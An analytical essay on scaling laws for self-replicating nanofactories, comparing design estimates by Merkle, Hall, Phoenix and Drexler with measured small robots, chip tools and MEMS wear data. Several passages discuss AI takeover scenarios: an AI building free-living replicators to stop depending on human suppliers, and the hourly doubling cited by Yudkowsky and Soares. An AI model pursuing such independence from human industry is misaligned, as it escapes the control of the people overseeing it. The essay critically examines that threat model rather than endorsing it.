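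Merkle's simpler version makes the arithmetic easier to follow. In the account by Freitas and Merkle, the final module joins eight half-metre blocks into a one-metre product in 100 seconds. Four half-size modules supply the blocks. Each has half as far to move its parts and so works twice as fast, turning out two blocks in 100 seconds. Sixteen quarter-size modules feed those four, and the pattern continues for 30 stages, down to blocks a nanometre across that take a ten-millionth of a second to handle. The first product appears after about 200 seconds, or 300 if no stage can start until the one before it has finished, and another follows every 100 seconds. The whole factory occupies about 16 cubic metres and could copy itself in about 1,600 seconds. (Freitas and Merkle write that eight products make up a factory, but 1,600 seconds is the time for sixteen.)

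Every stage processes the same mass per second. The smallest modules are by far the most productive per kilogram, so the factory needs very little of them, and all the stages that make parts smaller than a millimetre take up only about a thousandth of its volume. Making those modules ten times faster would not increase the output, because the final module would still take 100 seconds. The copying time is proportional to this 100 seconds, which is an assumption equivalent to material moving through the factory at about a centimetre a second.

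### How copying time grows with the factory

Doubling the dimensions of Merkle's factory multiplies its mass by eight but its output by only four, so the factory takes twice as long to make its own mass. Freitas and Merkle present a proof by Hall that the same rule holds for any strictly self-similar factory, meaning one in which each stage is a scale model of the next. The time such a factory takes to make its own mass grows as the cube root of that mass.

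The proof starts with a factory of mass 1 that makes its own mass in one unit of time. A designer takes n of these factories and adds a final stage of mass x to join their products. The new factory has mass n + x and produces n units of mass per unit of time, so its own-mass time is (n + x)/n. Since each stage is a scale model, the new final stage is n + x times as heavy as the old one, and its output opening, which is an area, is (n + x)^(2/3) times as large. Material moves at the same speed at every size, and this opening has to pass everything that the n factories make, so

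(n + x)^(2/3) = n

The mass therefore rises by a factor of n^(3/2), and the own-mass time rises by a factor of n^(1/2), the cube root of the rise in mass. In Merkle's scheme, n is 4.

Hall's result depends on the constant-speed law. If cycle time scaled as L^(1/2), as it does at constant acceleration, the same steps would make own-mass time grow as mass to the power 1/6. In a self-similar factory, own-mass time scales with length in the same way as the machines' cycle time.

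Hall also found that if the length of each unit grows by a different factor from its width, the time a factory takes to make its own mass can grow as the fourth root of its mass rather than the cube root. Biologists observe the same quarter-power trend in organisms. Hall's example is a tree of branching pipes inside a box, in which each pipe splits into two that are 0.79 times as long and 0.71 times as wide. A factory a thousand times heavier would then take 5.6 times as long to make its own mass, compared with ten times under the cube-root law. Hall warned that nobody yet knew whether real assembly machinery could follow this plan.

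If own-mass time rises more slowly with a factory's mass, shrinking the factory also speeds it up less. The factory in the running example shrinks in mass by a factor of 10^18. If own-mass time scales with the cube root of mass, it falls by a factor of a million, to 30 seconds. If it scales with the fourth root, it falls by a factor of about 32,000, to about 17 minutes.

Small factories copy themselves faster than large ones in either case, but they cannot make large products. A builder can let small replicators multiply first, then switch them to the main task. Hall calculates that the best time to switch is when the replicators' combined size reaches 69 per cent of the task's. A single one of his arms, which takes 28 hours to copy itself, would need more than 600 years to build a factory of two trillion atoms. If it copies itself for 17 generations first, the resulting 131,000 arms finish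 the job in another 42 hours, and the whole project takes about three weeks.

The two-trillion-atom factory consists of about 100 specialised mills with their supporting structure, and Hall's deliberately extreme estimate is that it could copy itself in two milliseconds. A builder could also work through a series of designs, each somewhat more complex than the last and twice as quick to copy. The building times then shrink fast enough that their total stays finite however many designs there are, at about a week and a half in Hall's example. Hall expects the builder to run out of designs well before reaching limits on materials, energy or instructions. Every design has to be ready almost from the start, so in practice the pace depends on how long it takes to design them all.

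### Machinery that makes no parts

The mass M in the formula includes everything the factory has to copy, and much of that doesn't place parts. If the machines that place parts make up a tenth of that mass, the factory takes ten times as long to produce its own mass as their cycle time suggests.

Self-contained replicators carry a particularly heavy load of this kind. Merkle explains in *Casing an assembler* that most proposed assemblers need a barrier to separate a clean workspace from the impure liquid outside. They also need instructions. According to Freitas and Merkle, the tape memory that directs the arm in Drexler's early replicator takes up most of the interior. Hall's simple arm avoids this by receiving broadcast instructions, which something else has to send.

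A small assembler can take in feedstock through simple intake sites if the supply is very pure by present standards and its builder can discard any unit that makes a mistake. Freitas and Merkle point out that this approach fails as the device grows, because more molecules pass through the intake and radiation is more likely to hit something. A larger assembler needs several stages of purification and some way to find and correct errors, all of which it also has to copy.

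*Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, Phoenix's 2003 paper, describes a tabletop nanofactory that includes many of these overheads. Its basic unit is a fabricator that builds a block 200 nanometres wide, about its own size. Each module contains several thousand fabricators, a computer, and small cranes that join the blocks. The computer and motors take up most of one side of the module. Channels between modules carry coolant and feedstock, and central tubes carry the growing blocks outward. Hollow pressurised panels keep air pressure from crushing the factory.

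A factory needs spare fabricators because radiation disables some of them. Phoenix estimates that a factory of 16,000 fabricators has about a 1 per cent chance per day of losing one to radiation. A tabletop factory needs more than 10^17 fabricators, so at that rate it would lose over ten billion in a three-hour production run. The design includes nine units for every eight it needs at each of four successive levels. As a result, only 4,096 of the 6,561 fabricators on one face of a module work at any time, and the rest are spares.

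Phoenix concludes that a factory of ten kilograms or less could make four kilograms of product in three hours. Dividing its mass by its output gives an own-mass time of seven and a half hours, but Phoenix puts the time for a duplicate at fifteen hours at best. (Freitas and Merkle give twelve in their summary of the design.)

| Design | Size | Copying time | What it needs from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
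| Hall's single arm | 10 million atoms | 28 hours | feedstock, broadcast instructions |
| Hall's set of mills | 2 trillion atoms | 2 milliseconds | feedstock, energy, instructions |
| Merkle's halving scheme | 16 cubic metres | 27 minutes | nanometre-sized blocks |
| Drexler's 1992 nanofactory | about 1 kg | 1 hour | dissolved small molecules |
| Phoenix's nanofactory | up to 10 kg | 15 hours | dissolved feedstock, power, cooling |

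These times differ by a factor of 50 million, and the lightest machine is the slowest. The spread comes far more from architecture and the designer's optimism than from size. Nobody has built any of these machines, and all five copying times rest on the assumption that mechanosynthesis (making chemical bonds by mechanically moving molecules into place) will work quickly and reliably.

Phoenix also criticises the earlier designs. He writes that Drexler's 1992 account does not describe the assembly operations, the robots that would perform them or how they would be controlled. This is a fair complaint about the detail of the machinery, although the contents list of Drexler's chapter includes headings for mass, delays, internal stocks, feedstock and information. Another reason Phoenix avoids mills is that each station in a mill performs only one reaction, and nobody had worked out how many stations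 a factory would need to make all its own parts.

### Szabo's objection

Nick Szabo's *Nanotechnology, Self-Reproduction & Agile Manufacturing* (1994) raised a broader form of this problem. Szabo credits Tim May with observing that counting molecules and operations per second is much easier than designing a machine that works correctly through perhaps trillions of physical states, from raw molecules to finished copy. An estimate of how long a machine takes to process its own mass of material relies only on the counting, so it leaves open whether the machine can make another like itself.

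Szabo worries most about closure, the requirement that the system make every kind of part it contains. Even if a design can make 99 per cent of its kinds of part, the machinery for the last 1 per cent, which engineers call the "vitamins", may need more new kinds of part than it supplies. He allows that building everything from diamond-like material simplifies the search for a design. But it also leaves fewer designs to choose from, and perhaps no arrangement of ten million carbon atoms can copy itself.

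He also suspects a basic trade-off between generality and speed. Bacteria copy themselves quickly but depend on other organisms for their food. He suggests that the simplest truly self-sufficient replicator may be the lichen, which grows slowly. By analogy, he expects very fast molecular robots that turn out one class of products and cannot copy themselves. Today's industrial robots fit this pattern at a larger scale. According to Foresight Institute's *Scaling KSRM Design Considerations*, almost all the robotic workcells that people have built are more complex than the things they make. (A KSRM is a kinematic self-replicating machine.)

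Szabo gave some replies himself. Nobody has a good theory of how complex a closed system has to be, so the pessimistic case is also a guess. The trillionth copy of one product is worth little, so owners of very fast robots would probably give up much of that speed for flexibility. Automated search might find designs too complex for human engineers. Life began somehow, which suggests that self-copying arrangements may be common among possible chemistries.

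The most important reply for the scaling argument is to drop the demand for full closure. Freitas and Merkle describe a scheme called exponential assembly, in which robot arms on two facing surfaces build more arms, doubling their number each time. The parts are made with chipmaking methods, and power and control signals come from outside. Hall's definition of self-replication also allows raw materials, energy and control to come from outside, and requires only that the system as a whole make each kind of machine it contains. In such a system, robots can build assembly lines that build robots, and neither has to copy itself directly.

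This makes copying easier but leaves the factory dependent on suppliers. If a factory makes 99 per cent of its mass and imports the rest, then by the time it has grown a hundredfold it has imported about as much as it originally weighed. From then on, it can double only as fast as its suppliers can double their deliveries. This is a minor problem for a company with good suppliers but a serious one for takeover scenarios, which assume the AI no longer needs human industry. A very capable AI would partly answer Szabo's objection, since it could search far more designs than any human team, but it could not find a closed design if none existed.

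### Fixed factories and free-living replicators

In 2004 Phoenix and Drexler published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, partly to counter the fear of "grey goo", a runaway mass of self-copying machines. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) summarizes the paper as arguing that molecular manufacturing is simpler and more efficient with systems that do not replicate themselves. Phoenix and Drexler describe a nanofactory that stays in one place, takes in prepared chemicals and cannot live off natural resources. It can still build a second nanofactory when someone instructs it to, so production can grow exponentially without any free-living machine.

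The formula for own-mass time shows why the fixed factory is more efficient. A free-living replicator has to find raw materials, purify them, gather energy, store its full instructions, and keep out water and dirt. The machinery for these jobs adds to M without adding to output. A fixed factory leaves most of them to outside equipment or spreads them over a very large number of fabricators. Hall reached a similar conclusion when he compared architectures. He argued that it is better to keep the whole population in one clean space, attached to a common framework that delivers materials and information, and that a machine floating in a nutrient solution like a bacterium is probably not the best design.

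This weakens the common step in the AI risk literature of applying a nanofactory's copying time to microscopic machines loose in the world. The hourly doubling that Yudkowsky and Soares cite for tiny factories matches Drexler's figure for a one-kilogram machine fed a prepared solution of small molecules. A microscopic machine that runs on air and sunlight would be smaller, which should make it faster under Hall's law, but a far larger share of its machinery would be unproductive. The nanofactory calculations don't give its copying time, so Freitas's sky-darkening machines need their own estimate.

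Phoenix and Drexler thought that people could build free-living replicators only with great difficulty and would have little incentive to try. An AI that wanted to do without human suppliers would have an incentive that manufacturers lack, and bacteria show that a free-living replicator can copy itself quickly.

A fixed factory might also become dangerous quickly. If a one-kilogram nanofactory doubled every hour, it would reach 1,000 tonnes after 20 hours and a million tonnes after 30. But to double again in the next hour, it would need at least a million tonnes of feedstock, about twice the world's hourly output of crude oil. Unless it had also built its own wells, mines and chemical plants, its growth would already have slowed to the pace of the industries supplying it.

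## Compare the law with small machines that have been built

Engineers can already test the claim about cycle times, because they have built delta robots at sizes from about a metre down to a couple of millimetres. Reymond Clavel introduced the delta robot in 1990 to pick up and place things in a chocolate factory. Three sets of thin rods hang from a fixed base and hold a small platform. The motors sit on the base, so the moving parts are light and the platform can start and stop quickly.

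### Delta robots from a metre to a millimetre

ABB's *IRB 360 FlexPicker* (2022) is a data sheet for a full-size delta robot. The version that carries up to one kilogram weighs 120 kilograms and works over a circle 1.13 metres wide. In its standard cycle, it lifts an object 25 millimetres, carries it 305 millimetres sideways, puts it down and returns. This takes 0.30 seconds with a load of 100 grams and 0.36 seconds with a full kilogram. ABB gives a top speed of 10 metres per second and an acceleration of about 150 metres per second squared, or 15 times gravity.

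McClintock, Temel and colleagues (2018), in *The milliDelta*, describe a Harvard robot that measures 15 by 15 by 20 millimetres and weighs 0.43 grams. Piezoelectric strips, which bend when a voltage is applied, move its arms. The team had it draw a circle 1.5 millimetres wide 75 times a second, which is more than 20 times the FlexPicker's cycle rate. Its platform moved at about 0.45 metres a second, less than a twentieth of the FlexPicker's top speed. (At 75 turns a second, that speed implies a circle about 1.9 millimetres wide. The robot was running at its resonant frequency and overshot, which fits the tracking error of 0.2 millimetres that the team measured.)

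The constant-speed law predicts that the two robots move at the same speed and that the small one accelerates much faster. Their accelerations are actually similar, at 150 metres per second squared for the FlexPicker and 215 for the milliDelta. A FlexPicker tracing the same 1.5-millimetre circle at its rated acceleration would complete about 70 turns a second, if its frame and controller could follow. Most of the milliDelta's gain in frequency therefore comes from the shorter path.

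The milliDelta also could not pick anything up, as Redwan Dahmouche, the inventor of a later French robot called MiGriBot, points out in CNRS News' *Meet the world's fastest microrobot*. He adds that a University of Tokyo robot managed to grip objects in 2020, but only 72 times a minute. MiGriBot has tweezers built into its platform. In *MiGriBot*, Leveziel, Haouas and colleagues report that the robot picked up a silicon cylinder less than half a millimetre wide, moved it 0.6 millimetres, released it and returned in 80 thousandths of a second. This cycle is less than four times as fast as the FlexPicker's, although the distance is 500 times shorter. In a slightly longer test cycle, which grips the cylinder twice and lasts 100 thousandths of a second, the outward move takes only 25 thousandths. If the return is equally quick, the robot spends half its time opening and closing its tweezers.

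A robot with no gripper can move much faster. *FilMBot* (Yu, Bettahar and colleagues, 2024) describes a magnetically driven arm, five centimetres tall and made of plastic film. It swings a light glass needle along a path at about 1.5 metres a second and follows commands at up to about 30 cycles a second.

If cycle time grows as L^n, any two robots give an estimate of n. The table compares each small robot with a lightly loaded FlexPicker, taking L as the distance moved in a cycle. The last column applies that n to the running case.

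| Robot | Distance moved | Cycles a second | Top speed | Exponent n | Shrunken factory's own-mass time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexPicker | 305 mm | 3.3 | 10 m/s | | |
| FilMBot (carries only a needle) | 15 mm | up to 30 | 1.9 m/s | 0.73 | 22 minutes |
| milliDelta (cannot grip) | 1.5 mm | 75 | 0.45 m/s | 0.59 | 2.7 hours |
| MiGriBot (grips and places) | 0.6 mm | 12.5 | 0.06 m/s | 0.21 | 20 days |

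None of the three exponents reaches the value of 1 used for the 30-second figure, and the one furthest from 1 comes from the only comparison that involves a complete manufacturing motion. The exponents are rough, because each comes from two machines of different designs and the data cover less than half of the millionfold range. They also depend on the choice of length, and the milliDelta's exponent rises to about 0.75 if L is the cube root of the robot's mass. Better small designs could raise all three exponents, since the small robots are laboratory prototypes, while companies have refined the large ones for decades.

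The comparison also favours small machines because it uses record-holders. McClintock and colleagues' table of existing delta robots includes a desktop model about 17 centimetres wide that runs at two cycles a second, slower than the FlexPicker. Leveziel and colleagues write that, before their own robot, those with microtweezers hardly exceeded one operation a second. Most designers of small robots wanted accuracy, and fine positioning takes time.

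The evidence for a steeper law comes from still smaller robots. *Scaling in Robot Design for Locomotion and Manipulation* (Man, 2025) describes "microDelta" robots made in two sizes with a laser-based 3D printer. The smaller one has a base 1.6 millimetres wide, and the robots resonate at more than 1,000 cycles a second. Comparing this with the milliDelta's 75 implies an exponent slightly above 1. The smaller microDelta also ran faster than the larger one, as theory predicts. However, manufacturing limits reduced the robots' torque and range of movement.

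A machine's resonant frequency gives only a rough upper limit on its working rate. MiGriBot's structure first resonates at 264 cycles a second, about 20 times its rate of picking and placing. If the same ratio held for a microDelta with a gripper, it would place around 50 parts a second. Compared with the FlexPicker, which is 700 times larger, that rate would give a scaling exponent of about 0.4.

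### Payload and speed

The figures for load and speed often come from separate tests. McClintock and colleagues give the milliDelta a payload of 1.31 grams, three times its own weight, based on the strongest upward push they measured while holding the platform still, 13.1 thousandths of a newton. At the acceleration of the fast circle, which the robot draws 75 times a second, the same force could move only about 61 milligrams, and the robot's own linkage weighs 60. Near resonance the flexing joints return some energy on each turn, which reduces the force the actuators have to supply, but the robot still cannot carry 1.31 grams at that speed.

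A fairer measure is how long a robot takes to move its own weight in parts. A FlexPicker moving a kilogram every 0.36 seconds needs 43 seconds. MiGriBot's moving mechanism weighs 65 milligrams, and the cylinder in the fast test weighed 0.07 milligrams, so it needs about 74 seconds, not counting its much bulkier actuators. Leveziel and colleagues also showed that it can lift 80 milligrams. If it could carry that much at full speed, it would need less than a tenth of a second. A well-designed small robot probably falls between these figures, but the range is too wide to tell from current hardware whether output per kilogram rises as a machine shrinks.

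### Resonators with high frequency and tiny travel

People sometimes cite the much higher frequencies of MEMS resonators as evidence for the law. MEMS, or microelectromechanical systems, are machines with micrometre-sized moving parts, which engineers usually make by chip-making methods. The resonators vibrate millions or even billions of times a second, and phones use them to keep time and filter radio signals.

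These devices confirm that stiffness and mass scale as the theory predicts, so a smaller beam vibrates at a higher frequency. They also show that small parts can survive very high accelerations. A silicon beam that vibrates ten million times a second and moves ten nanometres to each side has a peak acceleration of about four million times gravity, but its peak speed is only 0.6 metres a second, about that of a slow conveyor belt. A device that vibrates a billion times a second and moves a hundredth as far has the same peak speed.

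Such a beam transports nothing. It follows the same tiny path on every swing, and its springiness returns nearly all the energy, so the circuit driving it only has to replace small losses. A machine that places parts has to stop at a chosen spot, let go and return for the next part. It also has to travel about the width of a part to make room for the next one. So a machine ten micrometres long that moves only ten nanometres cannot place parts more than a few dozen atoms across.

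Freitas and Merkle raise this problem when they discuss how to position molecules. A piezoelectric crystal changes length by about one per cent when a voltage is applied, so it must be about ten micrometres long to move something 100 nanometres. A jointed arm 200 or 300 nanometres long could cover the same distance. The crystal is fast and precise, but because mass grows as L³, a device 40 times longer can weigh tens of thousands of times more.

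The small robots also need actuators that are large relative to their motion or total mass. MiGriBot uses piezoelectric strips with extensions that amplify their motion, and the assembly is 54.5 millimetres long for a stroke of one millimetre. In the milliDelta, actuators account for 370 of the 430 milligrams.

### Why magnetic motors weaken when they shrink

Robot designers accept these limits because the usual actuators, which use magnetic coils, do worse at small sizes. Chen, Kiziroglou and Yeatman (2025), in *Onboard visual micro-servoing on robotic surgery tools*, note that such actuators are hard to scale down. Inference Magazine's essay *And then we get the robots* calls an ordinary electric motor shrunk to its limit "a heat machine".

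At a fixed current per unit area of wire, the force between two coils falls as L⁴, so shrinking them gives no speedup. A motor with permanent magnets does better because the magnets' field does not weaken as they shrink. Its force falls only as L³, in proportion to weight, which gives the constant-acceleration law.

A designer can force more current through the wire. The full millionfold speedup requires constant stress, so the current per unit area must rise as 1/L, and the heat in each cubic centimetre of wire then rises as 1/L². A motor a thousand times smaller would produce a million times as much heat per unit volume. A single tiny motor can tolerate some of this extra heat because it loses heat easily, but a solid block of such motors could not. Magnetic drive still works well at a few centimetres, as in FilMBot, whose base holds coils that are heavy compared with the film they move.

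Electrostatic motors use the attraction between charged surfaces. The pull per unit area depends only on the strength of the electric field, so at a fixed field the force falls as L² and the force per kilogram rises as 1/L, which is the scaling that the constant-speed law requires. At ordinary sizes the pull is weak, because air sparks at about three million volts per metre. That limits the pull to about 40 pascals, while a magnetic field of one tesla can give 400,000. In a gap of a micrometre or two, a spark has little room to build up, so the field can reach around 100 million volts per metre and the pull about 44,000 pascals, a thousand times stronger than in a wide gap.

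At that pressure, a piece of silicon the size of its electrodes could reach roughly four metres a second within its own length, whatever its size. So electrostatic motors could in principle keep the parts of the shrunken factory moving at a metre a second. An electrode one micrometre square would pull with about 44 billionths of a newton, two million times the weight of a silicon cube of the same width. That is more than enough to accelerate small parts, though weight is a poor measure of the forces that hold them back at this scale. Man's microDelta robots use electrostatic drives of this kind, with interlocking combs that pull together when charged.

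### Robots smaller than a millimetre

Robots below a millimetre come closest to the free-living machines of the AI risk scenarios. For decades, the smallest robots that could sense, compute and move under their own control were at least a millimetre across. *Microscopic Robots That Sense, Think, Act, and Compute* (Lassiter, Lee et al., 2025) describes a swimming robot that does all three and measures 210 by 340 by 50 micrometres. It has solar cells, a temperature sensor, a processor and about 500 bits of memory. It moves by passing a small current between electrodes, which drags the surrounding liquid along. In one test, the robots compared successive temperature readings and changed direction until they found warmer water, without further instructions.

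They swim at three to five micrometres a second, or about 0.01 body lengths per second. Penn Engineering's announcement, *Penn and Michigan Create World’s Smallest Programmable, Autonomous Robots* (2025), gives a speed of up to one body length per second, about a hundred times higher. The announcement covers two papers, so the higher figure may come from the separate study of the propulsion system, *Electrokinetic Propulsion for Electronically Integrated Microscopic Robots* (2024). The lower figure is the right one to quote for the complete programmable robot.

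Larger swimming robots do much better by this measure. *An Autonomous Subgram SMA-Based Swimmer* (2026) compares several battery-powered designs under ten centimetres long. Three of them, weighing 34 to 240 grams, swim at 0.6 to 3.9 body lengths per second.

A lack of power per kilogram does not explain the difference. The three larger swimmers use between 8 and 21 watts per kilogram, and a FlexPicker uses about four. Lassiter and colleagues' robot has about 100 billionths of a watt available. If it is solid silicon, it weighs around eight millionths of a gram, so it has about 12 watts per kilogram. But viscous drag on an object of this size moving at four micrometres a second absorbs only around a billionth of the power that the robot's propulsion consumes. If the propulsion were one per cent efficient, the same power would move the robot at around a centimetre a second, or dozens of body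 lengths. The robots' low speeds give little support to the scaling law, but they are also weak evidence against it, because they reflect an early and very inefficient propulsion system.

Corsi, Noselli and DeSimone (2026), in *Hydrodynamics of robotic micro-swimmers in confinement*, similarly find no fundamental obstacle in the fluid mechanics. They tested a swimmer with a head 26 millimetres wide in glycerol, a thick liquid in which it faces the same balance of forces as a much smaller swimmer in water, and calculated how smaller copies would perform inside narrow tubes. Storing energy is harder, because at a fixed number of body lengths per second, the energy each cubic centimetre of the robot must store per metre travelled rises as 1/L. A small robot with a battery therefore has a short range, and Corsi and colleagues observe that most studies of microscopic swimmers supply the power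 from outside, using magnetic fields, light or ultrasound.

Microrobots usually depend on outside equipment. *Evolution of the Microrobots*, a review, describes many of them as just small structures, with the "real robotics" in a normal-sized system nearby that watches them through a camera and steers them. Electronics360 reports that MIT researchers printed grippers smaller than a grain of sand from magnetic gel, and that the grippers close when someone waves a magnet near them. *Control of Microrobots with Reinforcement Learning under On-Device Compute Constraints* (2025) notes that many demonstrations of even insect-sized walking robots rely on a tether to outside power and electronics. Lassiter and colleagues' robot needs much less outside equipment, but it still works only in liquid, and people have to supply the light that powers and programs it.

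Power also limits the robot's computing. Its small power budget rules out the leaky transistors of dense modern chips, so its memory holds only hundreds of bits. Lassiter and colleagues think a more advanced chip-making process could raise this nearly a hundredfold, enough for programs of a few thousand lines. Broadcasting instructions, as in Hall's design, would reduce the need for memory. None of these robots makes anything yet, and Lassiter and colleagues list building small structures among their long-term goals, so there is no measured manufacturing cycle time for a robot smaller than a millimetre.

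### What today's fine manufacturing tools produce

People already make micrometre- and nanometre-sized features in large numbers, but almost always with large machines. The time each machine takes to produce its own mass of product shows how much of the proposed speed depends on shrinking the tool as well as the product. The table uses round numbers for machine masses and outputs, so each of these times could easily be off by a factor of several.

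| Tool | Assumed machine | Assumed output | Own-mass time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning probe | 2 kg | 10 carbon atoms a second | 3 × 10^17 years |
| Two-photon 3D printer | 500 kg | 10 million spots a second, about 4 mg an hour | 15,000 years |
| Chip factory, patterned layers only | 10,000 tonnes of tools | 2.5 tonnes a year | 4,000 years |
| Chip factory, whole wafers | 10,000 tonnes of tools | 150 tonnes a year | 65 years |

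Phoenix worked out the case of the probe, and his rate of ten atoms a second is much faster than early experiments achieved. In 1989, IBM researchers took 22 hours to spell out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, or about 38 minutes per atom.

Two-photon printers, the kind of machine that made Man's microDelta robots, harden liquid resin at the focus of a laser. The estimate of how long one would take to print its own mass assumes spots 0.3 micrometres wide and a micrometre tall, and the speed of a fast laboratory machine that uses several beams. With ten times as many beams, the printer would still take 1,500 years, and it can make plastic parts but not lasers.

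The chip factory in the table processes 100,000 silicon wafers a month, each 30 centimetres wide and weighing about 130 grams. Most of that weight is plain silicon from a supplier, so the layers the factory adds, about ten micrometres thick in total, are a better measure of its work. The table excludes the building, which weighs far more than the tools.

The chip factory finishes fine features faster than any other tool here, even though a wafer typically takes around three months to pass through it. It is fast because it works in parallel. Each flash of a lithography machine prints the pattern for billions of features together, and a factory of this size can turn out more than 200 billion transistors a second. The smallest robots are also made in parallel. Lassiter and colleagues make theirs on wafers, hundreds at a time, at a projected cost of less than a cent each.

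These times are consistent with the scaling argument, and Drexler's supporters would say they illustrate it. A factory that weighs 10,000 tonnes and adds a few grams to each wafer is poorly matched in size to the parts it makes, and a nanofactory is meant to fix that mismatch. But the table shows that no tool now used to make fine features comes close to the running case's own-mass time of a year, let alone 30 seconds. The missing example is a small tool that makes small parts and is itself made of such parts.

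### One fast tool or many tools side by side

Robohub's *MiGriBot* reports that the MiGriBot performs 720 pick-and-place operations a minute, against at most 250 for the fastest industrial robots, and that more than 2,000 MiGriBots would fit in a square metre. Together they could perform some 24,000 operations a second, about 7,000 times as many as a single industrial FlexPicker. Less than a factor of four of this comes from faster cycles, and the remaining factor of 2,000 comes from using more robots.

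The 24,000 operations would also move little material. With the cylinder from the fast test, they would move less than two grams a second, while a FlexPicker moves nearly three kilograms a second in roughly the same floor space. If each small robot could lift 80 milligrams every time, the total would be about two kilograms a second, still less than the FlexPicker.

This follows from the scaling law. A robot of size L moves parts of mass proportional to L³ and occupies an area proportional to L². Under the constant-speed law, its cycle rate is proportional to 1/L, so the mass it moves per second per square metre does not depend on its size. Small robots are thinner and lighter, so they have a higher output per kilogram of robot. Raising the output of a given building requires stacking many layers of them, with passages to bring in material and remove products and heat. Feynman's billion lathes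 would need the same arrangement.

### Numbers to ask for

Most misleading comparisons give a frequency but leave out the distance moved, the load carried or the mass of the whole machine. McClintock and colleagues state that the milliDelta's frequency is 15 to 25 times that of other delta robots. The figure is correct, but the other robots carried loads over distances hundreds of times longer. Robohub's comparison of 720 operations with 250 leaves out the 500-fold difference in travel.

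The mass of the machine is the easiest of the three to overlook, because photographs usually show only the part that moves. In MiGriBot, that part is a folded piece of silicon and rubber that weighs 65 milligrams. A factory that copied itself would also have to copy the strips that bend this piece, the sensors that track the strips, the power supply and the computer that runs the control loop, and nobody has yet built any of those at a matching size.

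## Check friction, adhesion and wear

The speed laws describe moving masses but leave out contact between parts. Surfaces a few atoms apart attract each other, mainly through van der Waals forces, a weak pull that acts between all atoms. The energy needed to separate two flat faces is proportional to their area, L². The kinetic energy of a part at a fixed speed scales as L³, as does the energy a spring stores at a fixed strain. Lifting a part by its own height takes energy proportional to L⁴. As a machine shrinks, its motion, its springs and gravity therefore become less able to separate its parts.

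A silicon cube a millimetre wide, moving at a metre a second, carries about six times the energy needed to pull one of its faces off a perfectly smooth surface, assuming an adhesion energy of 0.2 joules per square metre. A cube a micrometre wide at the same speed carries about half a per cent of the energy needed to pull off one of its faces.

### Adhesion compared with weight

For a ball touching a flat surface, the van der Waals pull is

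F = A × R / (6z²)

where R is the ball's radius, z is the gap between the surfaces and A is a constant that measures how strongly the materials attract. For silicon, A is about 2 × 10^-19 joules, and touching surfaces are about 0.4 nanometres apart. The table gives the pull on a perfectly smooth ball and on a rough one that rests on three bumps, each with a radius of 10 nanometres.

| Silicon ball | Weight | Pull if smooth | Pull ÷ weight | Pull if rough | Pull ÷ weight |
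|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm wide | 1.2 × 10^-5 N | 1 × 10^-4 N | 9 | 6 × 10^-9 N | 0.0005 |
| 1 µm wide | 1.2 × 10^-14 N | 1 × 10^-7 N | 9 million | 6 × 10^-9 N | 500,000 |

Because of roughness, a grain of sand falls off a hand turned palm down, whereas a perfectly smooth grain would stick. The micrometre ball sticks even when rough. The material and surroundings matter too. In Clarkson University's course notes *London-van der Waals Force*, the pull between silicon surfaces in air is about ten times that between polystyrene surfaces, and water reduces the pull between polystyrene surfaces to about a seventh of its value in air.

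Small machines don't rely on gravity, so the force of a motor is a fairer comparison. An electrostatic motor with an electrode one micrometre square pulls with about 44 billionths of a newton. That is enough to free the rough ball but less than half of what the smooth one needs. Freitas calculates that two flat diamond plates one nanometre square and 0.4 nanometres apart attract each other with 0.07 billionths of a newton. (He gives the pressure as about 7 atmospheres, but it works out at about 700.) At that pressure, flat faces one micrometre square would attract each other with more than a thousand times the motor's force. Freitas notes that Drexler's mechanical computer allows one billionth of a newton to move rods with nanometre-square ends, which is more than enough for faces that small. A designer can therefore limit sticking by keeping the touching faces tiny or rough, or by letting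 them slide without separating.

A factory that places parts also has to release them, however. Industrial robots mainly have trouble gripping parts securely, but *Microassembly* (Böhringer, Fearing and Goldberg, 1998) describes the problem at the microscale as releasing them. According to *On the Forces between Micro and Nano Objects and a Gripper*, a particle smaller than a micrometre sticks to the gripper when it opens, and shaking the particle loose may send it out of the apparatus's field of view. MiGriBot, which handles parts hundreds of times larger, already seems to spend about half its cycle opening and closing its tweezers. If the shrunken factory's machines moved at full speed but also spent half their cycle opening and closing their grippers, its own-mass time would be a minute instead of 30 seconds.

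### Stiction in manufacture and storage

Engineers call it stiction when small parts stick together because surface forces exceed the forces available to separate them. It can ruin a micromachine before it ever moves. Manufacturers build the moving parts inside layers of silicon dioxide, then dissolve the layers with acid. As the liquid dries, its surface tension can pull thin parts down onto the chip, where they stay.

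*MEMS Reliability* (Tanner, Smith and colleagues, 2000), a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes several remedies for adhesion. Water-repellent coatings reduce it, and drying with carbon dioxide above its critical point avoids a liquid surface that would pull parts together. Neither is fully reliable. Some of Sandia's micromachines started at once, while others on the same chip needed a slight poke with a probe.

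Other machines worked when new but failed after sitting unused in a harmless environment. A few failed machines even started working again after more time in storage. Dry storage seemed better than storage at around 60 per cent humidity. This fits an earlier measurement by Sandia's Maarten de Boer and colleagues, who found that adhesion between a silicon beam and the surface below it rose exponentially between 30 and 90 per cent humidity. Microwave Journal's *Industry study on issues of MEMS reliability and accelerated lifetime testing*, a survey of companies, found that stiction and wear were the two leading causes of failure in MEMS that drive motion.

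### The Sandia microengine

The most detailed public wear tests used Sandia's microengine, in which two comb-shaped electrostatic drives, set at right angles, push and pull on a pin that turns a gear 76 micrometres across. Tanner, Miller and colleagues ran these engines at six speeds, each driving a second gear four times as large, until 220 had failed (*The Effect of Frequency on the Lifetime of a Surface Micromachined Microengine*, 1998). An engine counted as failed when its gear could no longer complete a turn at one revolution a second. At two speeds the engines fell into a weaker and a stronger group, which the table shows separately.

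| Revolutions a second | Median revolutions to failure | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 860, weaker group | 190,000 | 4 minutes |
| 860, stronger group | 908 million | 12 days |
| 1,204 | 291,000 | 4 minutes |
| 1,500 | 322,000 | 4 minutes |
| 1,720 (the drive's resonance) | 290,000 | 3 minutes |
| 2,408, weaker group | 1.2 million | 8 minutes |
| 2,408, stronger group | 249 million | 29 hours |
| 3,000 | 1.3 million | 7 minutes |

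Most engines ran smoothly at first, then grew sticky and jerky, and finally seized or rocked back and forth. Electron microscope images showed debris packed around the pin and the hub.

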